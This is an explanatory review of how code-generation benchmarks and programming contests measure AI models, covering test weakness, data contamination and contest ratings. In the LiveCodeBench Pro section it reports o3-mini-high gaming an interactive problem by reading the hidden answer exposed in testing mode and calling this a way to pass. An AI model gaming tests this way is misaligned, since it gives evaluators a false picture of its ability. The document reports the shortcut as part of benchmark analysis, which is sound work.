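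Liu and colleagues' results also show that the choice of tests mattered far more than their number. They looked for the smallest set of tests that still caught every wrong program other models had written. GPT-4 scored 78.7% on the resulting set of about 14 tests per problem, close to its 76.2% on the full set. It scored 86.0% on a set of about 11 tests per problem, chosen to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full set.

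### APPS

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practice and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. Half are for training and half for testing. The descriptions average 293 words, and most test problems require a complete program that reads its input and prints an answer. The problems have three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Problems in the test set | Typical task |
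|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 1,000 | Count the vowels in a text |
| Interview | 3,000 | Work with trees or graphs, as in a job interview |
| Competition | 1,000 | A problem from a leading school or university contest |

Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores. The test case average is the share of tests that a program passes, averaged over all problems. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. If a model writes ten programs and each passes nine of its ten tests, the test case average is 90% and the strict accuracy is zero.

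GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems but solved only 3.9% of the problems. On competition problems it passed 6.5% of the tests and solved none of the problems. Passing some tests is weak evidence that a program is nearly right. If the answer is always "YES" or "NO", a program that always prints "NO" may pass half the tests without reading the input. Hendrycks and colleagues reported the share of tests passed (test case average) because the share of problems solved (strict accuracy) was too low in 2021 to show much progress, and they suggested that later work might drop the test case average.

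A program that passes every test, as strict accuracy requires, can still be a poor solution. One problem is to count how many substrings of a string of digits are even numbers. A version of GPT-2 passed all 18 tests with a program that converts every substring to a number and checks whether it is even. For a string of 50,000 digits, that program would have to check 1.25 billion substrings. A number is even whenever its last digit is, so a program could instead count the even substrings in a single pass over the string.

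Scores on APPS rose quickly. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 with CodeChain, a 2023 method, scored 71.1%, 55.0% and 23.3% on the three levels.

### AlphaCode and CodeContests

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to compete with people in programming contests at a roughly average level. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced CodeContests, the dataset used to train and test the system. It has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing. All the validation and test problems come from Codeforces and appeared after the training data was collected.

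The largest AlphaCode model has 41 billion parameters. It first trained on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then on people's solutions to contest problems. The system handles a new problem as follows:

1. The model writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, each request includes a random difficulty rating and random labels for the type of algorithm.
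2. The system runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail. This usually removes more than 99%, but thousands may remain.
3. Another model writes new test inputs. The system runs the remaining programs on them and puts programs that give the same outputs into one cluster. It does not need to know the right outputs for this.
4. The system submits one program from each of the ten largest clusters, starting with the largest.

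The last step works because correct programs have to produce the same outputs, while wrong programs can be wrong in many different ways, so the largest clusters are more likely to be right. Clustering also avoids using several of the ten submissions on programs that do the same thing.

The largest model with clustering solved 21.0% of the validation problems with a thousand samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added between four and five percentage points on average, so the number of samples needed for further progress grows very quickly.

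Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They ran the system after the contests, submitted its programs to the site, and estimated the time penalties it would have received. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, ranging from 20.9% to 73.9% across contests. AlphaCode's estimated rating put it in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The second figure looks better, probably because strong programmers enter more contests and so are a larger share of each contest's participants than of all users. Codeforces used its own full set of tests, so weak tests in CodeContests did not affect these results.

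### Wrong programs among the accepted ones

A third of the APPS test problems have only two or three tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the GPT-Neo programs that passed these tests and found that 8 of 12 were wrong on problems with two tests, and 1 of 6 on problems with three. They reported a false positive rate below 1% because they divided the 8 wrong programs by the 886 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not correctly solved. This is the usual definition in statistics, but the rate is low mainly because almost all of GPT-Neo's programs were bad enough to fail any test. To judge how far to trust a score, readers need the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which was two thirds for problems with two tests.

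Li and colleagues measured that share for three benchmarks. For each, they examined by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a small AlphaCode model had apparently solved.

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests before extra tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests with extra tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

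The original CodeContests tests were weak partly because Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so most of the large ones were missing. Li and colleagues made new inputs by changing existing ones, for example by raising a number or swapping two letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. They also removed validation and test problems that still had too few tests, so the improvement does not come from the new tests alone. They did not repair APPS or HumanEval, so there are no post-repair figures for those two.

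Each percentage comes from only 50 programs, so the 4% is two wrong programs, and the true rate could be above 10%. The model also had different numbers of attempts per problem (200 on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests), and more attempts give a wrong program more chances to pass. A stronger model that makes one attempt should have fewer false positives, as GPT-4's rate of one in seven on HumanEval suggests.

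The extra tests helped much less against slow programs. After the repair, 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow for the contest. Slightly changing a small input produces another small input, on which even a very inefficient program finishes in time.

### What success by sampling says about understanding

AlphaCode generates thousands of programs or more for each problem, runs them on the example tests, and submits ten. A person who worked this way would not seem to understand the problem very well. Fewer than 1% of the programs from its largest model passed even the example tests, so much of the system's success came from running programs and discarding the failures. With a million samples per problem, the model found at least one program that passed the examples on 92% of the validation problems, but it solved only 32% with ten submissions and no clustering.

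A model that solves contest problems by sampling must be using the description to get close, because there are so many possible programs that random ones would practically never work. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting some problem statements and measuring how many of a smaller model's samples still solved the original problem.

| Description given to the model | Samples that solved the original problem |
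|---|---|
| Original | 17.1% |
| Same problem, wordier | 19.4% |
| Same problem, with the algorithm described in words | 19.7% |
| Related but different problem | 3.2% |
| Opposite problem | 0.1% |
| Important details missing | 0.03% |

When given a description of the opposite problem, the model almost never solved the original one, which suggests that it did not just recognize the topic and reproduce a typical solution. Consistently renaming up to six variables in the description lowered the share of problems solved only slightly, from 13.5% to 12.1%. Li and colleagues also found no sign that the model had copied the main logic of its solutions from the training data. The text that the solutions shared with the training data was mostly routine code for reading input.

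Another experiment suggests that working out the algorithm was a large part of the difficulty. When Li and colleagues simplified the description of a problem, the share of correct samples rose from 3.0% to 15.7%. The random labels also influenced which algorithm the model tried. One problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide P. The numbers 2 and P − 1 always work, because both leave a remainder of 1. Out of roughly 2,000 samples for each label, 29 were correct with "number theory" and 9 with "brute force".

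AlphaCode's results are therefore good evidence that the model used the meaning of problem statements. They are weak evidence that it could tell whether its own programs were right, because the system relied on the example tests and on agreement among samples to decide that.

### Repairing the contest tests

Another fault of the added tests in CodeContests is that many rejected correct programs. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked 1.18 million of these tests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules of their problems. For example, a problem may promise that a list of tasks contains no circular dependencies, but changing one number in a valid input can create one, and the problem then has no answer.

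Wang and colleagues also ran 1.72 million human submissions, which Codeforces and other sites had already judged, on the CodeContests tests for 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Invalid inputs caused some of these rejections. Others happened because some problems have several right answers, but the tests accept only the stored one. For example, a task that asks for any order in which to do a set of jobs may have thousands of valid answers.

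This does not contradict the 4% false positive rate that Li and colleagues measured. They checked only programs that the tests had accepted, and only on validation problems, so they could not have noticed correct programs that the tests rejected.

To replace the tests, Wang and colleagues had one language model write a program that generates inputs for each problem, including large and awkward ones. A second model wrote a validator, which checks that each input obeys the problem's rules, and errors went back to the first model for correction. Other generated programs check answers to problems with several solutions. With an average of 25 new tests per problem, over 80% more problems met Wang and colleagues' standard of accepting at least 90% of correct submissions and rejecting at least 90% of wrong ones. With 98 tests, almost twice as many did. All the new inputs pass the validators, but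 a validator can omit a rule that the model overlooked in the problem statement, so some inputs are still invalid.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on programs that are too slow. In its example, a program has to add up the distances from every node of a tree to the root. A simple program walks each path step by step. A random tree with 100,000 nodes is usually only a few dozen levels deep, so the program needs a few million steps at most. If the nodes form a single chain, the program needs about five billion steps. Random tests almost never produce such a chain, so someone has to create that test deliberately.

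He and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to describe several flawed solutions to each problem and then to write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail. They combined these inputs with simpler tests and kept only those on which human-written solutions agreed. The table gives the percentage of accepted programs that were correct and fast enough for the easiest and hardest groups of problems.

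| Author of the programs | Easiest, CodeContests-style tests | Easiest, new tests | Hardest, CodeContests-style tests | Hardest, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.6 | 95.2 | 10.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 99.2 | 57.7 | 82.4 |
| People | 94.2 | 93.3 | 56.8 | 64.2 |

The percentages depend on the programs as well as the tests. Suppose tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. If a weak model writes 1,000 programs and 10 are correct, the tests also accept about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted programs are correct. If a strong model writes 1,000 programs and 500 are correct, the same tests accept 25 wrong ones, and 95% of the accepted programs are correct. Weak tests therefore inflate a score most, relative to its true value, when a model can solve few of the problems. Even with the new tests, over a third of the accepted human programs for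 the hardest problems were still wrong or too slow.

Writing tests that expose a fault is difficult for language models too. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on programs that gave wrong answers but 20.9% on those that ran too slowly. Human experts did much better than any of the models.

Better tests also matter for training, because many models now learn to program from rewards for code that passes tests. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same problems with two sets of tests. The share of new problems it solved in one attempt rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with their own tests and fell to 37.0% with tests from TACO, an older collection. These differences are small for an evaluation on 105 problems. The gap was clearer with ten attempts per problem, when the model solved 64.8% after training with their tests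 and 57.1% after training with TACO's.

### Failures by type of algorithm

AlphaCode did worst on dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. Its largest model solved 8.8% of these problems, compared with 28.2% of those involving mathematics and 25.0% of those suited to a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step. Dynamic programming problems are also harder on average, so the low score may not mean that the model had trouble with a particular kind of reasoning. In CodeContests, about two thirds of them belong to the hardest of three levels, compared with about a quarter of the greedy problems (Jha and Jha, 2026, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*).

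Jha and Jha removed most of this imbalance by testing GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 problems, with 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels. When the models had to explain their approach before writing code, Claude solved between 60.0% and 68.9% of the problems of each type, a difference of four problems out of 45. Difficulty mattered far more than type for Claude, although Jha and Jha emphasize the differences between types. Claude solved 91.4% of the easy problems, 70.5% of the medium ones and 28.6% of the hard ones, while GPT-4o solved 61.9%, 39.0% and 9.5%.

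The scores could be too high or too low. Jha and Jha used at most three public tests per problem, which would let many wrong programs pass. Only one of the 314 failures in this setting was for running too slowly. They also required the exact expected output, so the tests could reject valid alternative answers. A limit of 2,048 tokens sometimes cut Claude off before it finished its code, which makes the study a poor measure of what a current model can do on hard problems.

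### Current use

HumanEval no longer distinguishes between strong models. GPT-4 failed only 19 of its problems in 2023, or 39 with the EvalPlus tests, and each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points. Memorization may also raise scores on all three benchmarks, because their solutions have been public for years. Wang and colleagues classify APPS and CodeContests as training sets. They tested their trained models' programming ability on a newer benchmark, LiveCodeBench, as did He and colleagues.

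## LiveCodeBench and LiveCodeBench Pro: problems newer than the model

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a problem that did not exist when its training data ended. Programming contests are a convenient source of such problems, because sites such as Codeforces regularly publish new ones and date each one. Researchers can compare a model's scores on problems released before and after its training cutoff. If it solves many older problems but few newer ones of similar difficulty, it probably saw the older ones, or their solutions, during training. LiveCodeBench, released in 2024, turned this method into a regular benchmark.

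### GPT-4 and September 2021

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a training cutoff of September 2021, the engineer Horace He found that it solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but if the ten successes were distributed at random among the twenty problems, the chance that all ten would be on the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

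The AI Snake Oil newsletter post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reported a follow-up test with problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo for signs of memorization. They used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. After adjusting for the problems' official difficulty, they found that the models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub if those problems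 were released before the models' training cutoff. They found no significant link for later problems.

This is stronger evidence than a drop in scores alone. Scores would also fall if newer problems were harder, but that would not explain why the number of GitHub copies stopped mattering. However, people had at most about two years to copy the newer problems, so the number of copies probably varies less among them, which makes a link harder to detect.

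### How LiveCodeBench works

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems that appeared between May 2023 and May 2024: 267 from AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode (a site where people practice for job interviews) and only 9 from Codeforces. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest problems, which almost every model of the time would have failed, and problems with several right answers, which cannot be graded by simply comparing outputs. Each problem has 17 tests on average. AtCoder publishes its tests but LeetCode does not, so Jain and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that generate inputs for most of the LeetCode problems.

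To compare models fairly, evaluators use only problems published after the latest of the models' training cutoffs. If a developer has not published a model's cutoff, evaluators use the model's release date.

LiveCodeBench has four tasks:

- In code generation, the model reads a problem and writes a program, which has to pass hidden tests.
- In self-repair, a model whose program failed sees the error message or a failed test and gets another try.
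- In code execution, the model reads a program and an input and predicts the output.
- In test output prediction, the model reads the problem and an input, but no program, and predicts the correct output.

Suppose the problem is to count the pairs of equal numbers in a list, and the input is `[4, 4, 4]`. For test output prediction, the model must work out from the description that the answer is 3. For code execution, it must follow the given program, which may count the pairs indirectly.

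Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others. Code generation scores had a correlation of 0.98 with self-repair scores and 0.89 with code execution scores. These correlations don't show that the tasks measure a single ability, because the models ranged from very small to the best of 2024, and large models tend to be better at everything. Some models gained much more than others from a chance to repair their programs. GPT-4 Turbo's score on medium problems rose from 24.5% to 36.9%, but Gemini Pro's rose only from 8.5% to 9.4%.

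Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench's easy problems with HumanEval, scored with the extra EvalPlus tests. A small DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 59.8% of HumanEval but only 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Most of the models with a large gap were open models that had been trained further, while the closed models did about equally well on both. Jain and colleagues suspect that the open models' extra training data was too close to HumanEval. The data may have included leaked HumanEval problems, or just many similar short functions.

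### Where the scores fell

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model had the largest drop, solving about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matches its stated training cutoff. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

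Monthly scores are noisy because there are only about 18 LeetCode problems per month. A score of 40% on 18 problems could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so a ten-point dip in a single month may just be noise. The fall in the DeepSeek base model's scores is probably too large to be explained this way.

GPT-4 Turbo had a cutoff of April 2023, so all the problems were new to it, and its scores did not change drastically over the year. If LeetCode had become much harder in September, GPT-4 Turbo should have done worse too, so contamination is the best explanation for DeepSeek's drop.

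The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for all models. Claude 3 also showed no drastic drop after its August 2023 cutoff, although it could have been trained on several months of the problems. Training data from a given period may not include that period's problems, or a model may be trained on a problem without retaining enough to solve it.

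### Other reasons for a drop

Scores may also fall because newer problems are harder or different in style. Comparing programming languages can help test this explanation. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones, and its success rate in Scala dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in public code, its success rate stayed low and stable. Harder problems should have lowered all four scores, so the difference suggests that GPT-4o had seen Java and Scala solutions to the older problems. The low OCaml and Haskell scores weaken this evidence because they had less room to fall.

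Contest organizers may also change their problems in response to AI. For *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a harder benchmark discussed below, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tracked models over successive contests with a rating that accounts for how hard people found each problem. The rating of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organizers may have started choosing problems that models do badly on, to stop contestants from using models to cheat. If so, scores on new problems would fall even if no model had memorized the old ones, and correcting for human difficulty would not remove the effect.

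Training cutoffs are also imprecise. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained first on data up to September 2025 and later on data up to May 2026. An evaluator who used the first date would treat eight months of possibly familiar problems as new.

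### The same problems with new stories

Retelling a problem avoids some of these difficulties because it changes the wording but not the task. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote CoREB's solutions from retold LiveCodeBench problems. Xue and colleagues had both models solve the original versions too, again in five languages. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every test.

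| Model | Contest dates | Original text | Retold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | September 2024 to January 2025 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January to April 2025 | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 34.7 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January to April 2025 | 28.5 | 30.3 |

Gemini did worse on the retold problems in both periods. Claude scored 12.3 points lower when the older problems were retold, but slightly higher when the newer ones were. Xue and colleagues conclude that both models had partly memorized the original problems, and that Claude had memorized only those from before its cutoff in January 2025.

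The dates only partly support this. Anthropic says Claude's knowledge is reliable up to January 2025, but Claude's training data runs to July 2025, after the last of the contests. Gemini's cutoff is also January 2025, yet it lost 6.5 points on problems that mostly appeared later. Xue and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training data included problems right up to the cutoff, but that could explain the loss on only the earliest of these problems.

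Retelling may also have made some problems harder to understand. Both models read the same text, so on the newer problems this would have to affect Gemini but not Claude. Xue and colleagues also mention that checking the tests during the rewriting may have removed programs that had passed only because the original tests were weak, which would lower scores even if retelling did not affect what the models could recall.

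The results by language are puzzling too. On the newer problems, Gemini scored 14.3 points lower in Ruby but only 1.1 lower in C++. Most public solutions to contest problems are in languages such as C++ and Python, so if Gemini had memorized programs, the drop should have been larger in C++. It may have remembered the method instead, which it could use in any language, but this does not explain why the drop was largest in Ruby. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the paper reports no margins of error and the five programs for one problem are likely to succeed or fail together.

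The scores in the experiment by Xue and colleagues are also surprisingly low. Even in Python, neither Gemini 3 Flash nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 50%. Vals AI's results page, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), lists Gemini 3 Flash at 85.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning at 73.0%, also in Python but over a longer range of contest dates. The experiment's prompt allowed only code, with no comments or explanation, and a model with less room to work out an answer may rely more on recall. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a problem can affect these models, but a weak basis for estimating how much memory adds to their scores under normal conditions.

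### Reworded problems in the training data

Rewording a problem may keep a model from recognizing it, and can also keep developers from finding it in training data, because they usually remove benchmark problems by searching for identical runs of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what such searches miss in Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They searched all the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the initial data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

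An embedding model found the training texts most similar to each benchmark problem, and two versions of Gemini classified whether each text was a semantic duplicate. A text is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark problem, even if the two are worded differently. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning `[1, [2, 3]]` into `[1, 2, 3]`, and the training data contained a function that did the same thing with different code.

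Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked. Standard cleaning methods, all combined, removed only 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The 76% figure depends heavily on the judge, because a single accepted match counts a problem as contaminated. In a sample Spiesberger and colleagues labeled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, but even if only 1% of unrelated pairs got through, a problem with 100 such pairs would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because the judge also missed real duplicates and they searched only part of the data. A more cautious figure is 28.4%, the share of Codeforces problems whose single closest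 match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is much more secure, since the judge accepted about 40% of a sample of close matches.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. A programmer who learned from a textbook how to flatten a list is not cheating when an exam asks for it. Almost any large collection of code will contain the answers to short, common tasks like those in MBPP. The problem is treating the score as evidence that a model can handle tasks unlike any it has seen.

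Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. Before this training, it scored 46.4%. Exact copies raised its score to 63.0% on the duplicated half but only to 48.8% on the other. Reworded copies raised it to 55.1% on the duplicated half and 53.6% on the other. They also raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, while exact copies did not.

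The model therefore seems to have learned something about writing short functions in general from the reworded problems, although each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. This result does not fit the "shallow generalization" in the paper's title, which means improvement on one benchmark that does not carry over to related ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found that pattern on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Their estimate that duplicates at a realistic rate add 10 to 11 points also comes from MuSR, so it should not be applied to code.

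A date split cannot detect older problems that have different text but the same solution method. A contest problem published next week will have new text, but its solution may use the same method as a problem from 2015. Solving it shows that the model can recognize and adapt a known method, which takes more than recalling one answer, but it doesn't show that the model can invent a method.

### When exposure makes no difference

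Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested whether contamination always raises scores on code tasks. They distinguished four cases, in which a model has seen only the inputs of a test, only the outputs, both in separate places, or both as a pair. For code generation, the input is a description and the output is the program.

Yang and colleagues compared how two larger models, LLaMA and StarCoder, performed on examples from the published training data and on altered versions the models should not have seen. Only paired examples affected scores, raising them by 5.6% to 21.8% on code generation and by 6.5% to 18.4% on describing code in words.

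The researchers trained two much smaller models, RoBERTa and a small GPT-2, from scratch, which gave them complete control over the data. Even adding paired test examples to the initial training data had no significant effect on scores after the models were fine-tuned for the task. Without fine-tuning, the contaminated GPT-2 did much better than the clean one, so fine-tuning had apparently taught both versions enough to hide the advantage.

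These results help explain why a model such as Claude 3 may show no drop in score at its training cutoff. They do not show that contamination is harmless in current models, which are far larger and may have been trained on the same problem many times. Yang and colleagues scored the generated code by its similarity to a reference solution, without running it, so their percentages do not show how much the share of problems solved would change.

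### Harder problems and a contest rating

LiveCodeBench Pro, released in June 2025, was a response to LiveCodeBench's relatively easy problems and to claims that models had overtaken the best human contestants. Zheng and colleagues, who include medalists from international programming contests, collected 584 problems from Codeforces, university contests, and national and international olympiads. They excluded LeetCode because its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data. They saved each problem as it appeared in a live contest, before anyone had published a solution, and used the contest sites' systems to judge solutions.

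Contest sites rate problems and people on the same scale. On Codeforces, a person whose rating equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. For a rating r and a difficulty d, the chance is

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

This is the Elo formula, which chess players use to predict the results of games. A contestant rated 2100 has a 91% chance of solving a problem rated 1700, a 9% chance at 2500, and about a 0.6% chance at 3000. Zheng and colleagues ran each model on the problems and chose the rating that best fit its successes and failures. They also assumed in advance that some ratings are more plausible than others, so that a model that solves nothing doesn't get a rating of minus infinity.

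The rating allows fairer comparisons between topics than the share of problems solved, because it accounts for difficulty. The model o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use two pointers (scanning a list from two positions) but only 37% of those that need a segment tree (a structure for answering questions about parts of a list). The segment tree problems were much harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777. After adjusting for this, the model was stronger on segment trees, with a rating of 2495, than on two pointers, where its rating was 1923.

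Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium, and the rest as hard. Some results from 2025 follow, as percentages of problems solved in one attempt without tools.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1 | 53.5 | 0 | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 16.9 | 0 | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3 | 9.9 | 0 | 1442 |
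| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 992 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9 | 0 | 0 | 889 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.7 | 0 | 0 | 557 |

Every easy and medium percentage in the table matches a whole number of problems out of 71, so the table seems to cover 71 problems at each of these levels, not all 584. If so, o4-mini-high's 53.5% means it solved 38 problems, and chance could shift that score by about 12 points either way.

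The zeros on hard problems, which attracted attention, add little information beyond the models' ratings. By the rating formula, a person rated 2116, in the top 1.5% of contestants, would solve a problem rated 3000 about once in 160 tries, so such a person would probably also have scored zero. The zeros confirm that these models were well below the very best people, but they don't show a special inability to solve hard problems.

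### What the medalists found

The medalists labeled each problem by what it mainly requires. Knowledge-heavy problems need a known technique and a careful implementation. Logic-heavy problems need a long derivation, often mathematical. Observation-heavy problems become easy after one insight. In one of these, two players take turns repainting a row of red and blue cells, and the program must determine who wins. The solution depends on noticing that a table of values for rows of different lengths eventually repeats every 34 entries. A program that uses this pattern takes fewer than 20 lines.

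Most models did well on the first two types, but their ratings fell below 1500 on several kinds of observation-heavy problem, such as games and greedy algorithms. People's ratings varied less across topics. Dynamic programming, where AlphaCode had its lowest success rate, was one of o4-mini-high's strongest topics after adjusting for difficulty.

The medalists also examined, line by line, 125 failed programs by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors than the people in the algorithm itself and 25 fewer in implementing a sound algorithm. From this and the results by topic, Zheng and colleagues concluded that high scores came mostly from precise implementation and the use of tools, "not superior reasoning".

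The comparison of failures has a serious weakness, because people can run a program on the examples in the problem statement before they submit it, and o3-mini could not. Forty-five more of the model's programs than of the human ones failed these examples. A person with the same wrong idea would often have seen the program fail and not submitted it, so it would not appear among the human failures. Some of the difference in algorithm errors may therefore exist because o3-mini could not run code.

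Other results in the same paper count more directly against the conclusion that precise implementation explains most of the models' success. DeepSeek R1, a version of DeepSeek V3 trained to reason at length before answering, was rated 885 points higher than V3. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, the difference was nearly 1,400 points. Extra reasoning should not have helped this much if success depended mostly on implementation. Implementation was not always a strength, either. Without tools, o4-mini-high wrote an unusually large number of programs that did not compile.

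The effect of tools is also hard to separate from that of reasoning. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that ten attempts without tools raised o4-mini's rating at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334, and they attribute most of the remaining gap to tools. With a terminal, a model can solve small cases by brute force and look for a pattern, such as the repetition in the repainting game. Human contestants do this too, and choosing the cases and interpreting the pattern are part of solving the problem.

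o3-mini-high did take a shortcut on one interactive problem, a type in which a program has to discover hidden information by querying the judge. The model wrote a program that checked whether the input included the hidden answer, as it does in a special testing mode, and printed that answer if so. Otherwise, the program gave a fixed answer that would usually be wrong. The model's explanation described this as a way to pass.

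All these scores are now out of date, and the diagnosis covers only o3-mini, a model from January 2025. AI systems have since matched the best human teams in official contests, so the claim that experts still have a clear lead no longer holds. The results still support a narrower finding that models in early 2025 had more uneven skills than people with the same overall rating, and did worse when a problem depended on an unfamiliar insight. They do not show that reasoning contributed little to the high scores.

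### How a live benchmark ages

The original LiveCodeBench no longer separates the strongest models. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 90.5%, in tests by the company Vals AI. The next two models had 89.8% and 89.5%, and the top 35 were within about five points of each other. The ranking has also become a poor guide to ability. GPT-5 Mini, a small and cheap model, scored 86.6%, ahead of the newer and far more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.6%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models.

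The newest version that Vals AI lists, v6, contains over 1,000 problems and ends in 2025. The most recent problems Xue and colleagues took from it date from April of that year. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that Anthropic's current models have a cutoff of June 2026. Every problem in v6 predates that cutoff, so it is impossible to compare these models' scores on problems from before and after it. LiveCodeBench has become a fixed set of public problems like HumanEval, and a score of 90% on it may include an unknown amount of recall.

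Adding problems again would help only partly. *Beyond Passing Tests* points out that cutoffs this recent leave only a few months of new problems. The contests from January to April 2025 supplied 175 problems. At that rate, five months would supply roughly 220, and a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about four points, larger than the gaps between the leading models. The review also found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, so evaluators would have to estimate one or wait for problems published after each model's release. By the time there are enough problems, the developers will often have released a newer model with a later cutoff.

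## Programming contests against people in 2025 and 2026

The organizers of an official contest keep its problems secret until the start, so a system that enters during the contest without internet access cannot have seen them before. The judges use their full set of tests, including the kind of large inputs that CodeContests lacked and that slow programs fail. People work on the same problems, so a system's score can be compared with theirs. AlphaCode's contest results came from simulations after the contests had ended, but since 2025 several AI systems have competed live.

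### How the contests keep score

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school students, and the ICPC World Finals are for university teams. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds two finals in Tokyo each year, each with 12 human finalists.

| Contest | Format | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Individuals, six problems, two five-hour sessions | Points, up to 100 per problem |
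| ICPC World Finals (2025) | Teams of three with one computer, 12 problems, five hours | Problems solved, then time |
| AtCoder algorithm final (2026) | Individuals, five problems, seven hours | Points for solved problems, then time |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Individuals, one open-ended problem, ten hours in 2025 and two days in 2026 | Quality of the solutions found |

An IOI problem has several subtasks with different limits on the input. For example, a slow program might earn 30 points for handling lists of up to 1,000 numbers, while the other 70 points require a program that can handle a million. Contestants may submit 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal. At the ICPC, a program must pass every test to count, and the top four teams win gold. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in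 Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules and presents the NVIDIA contest system discussed below.

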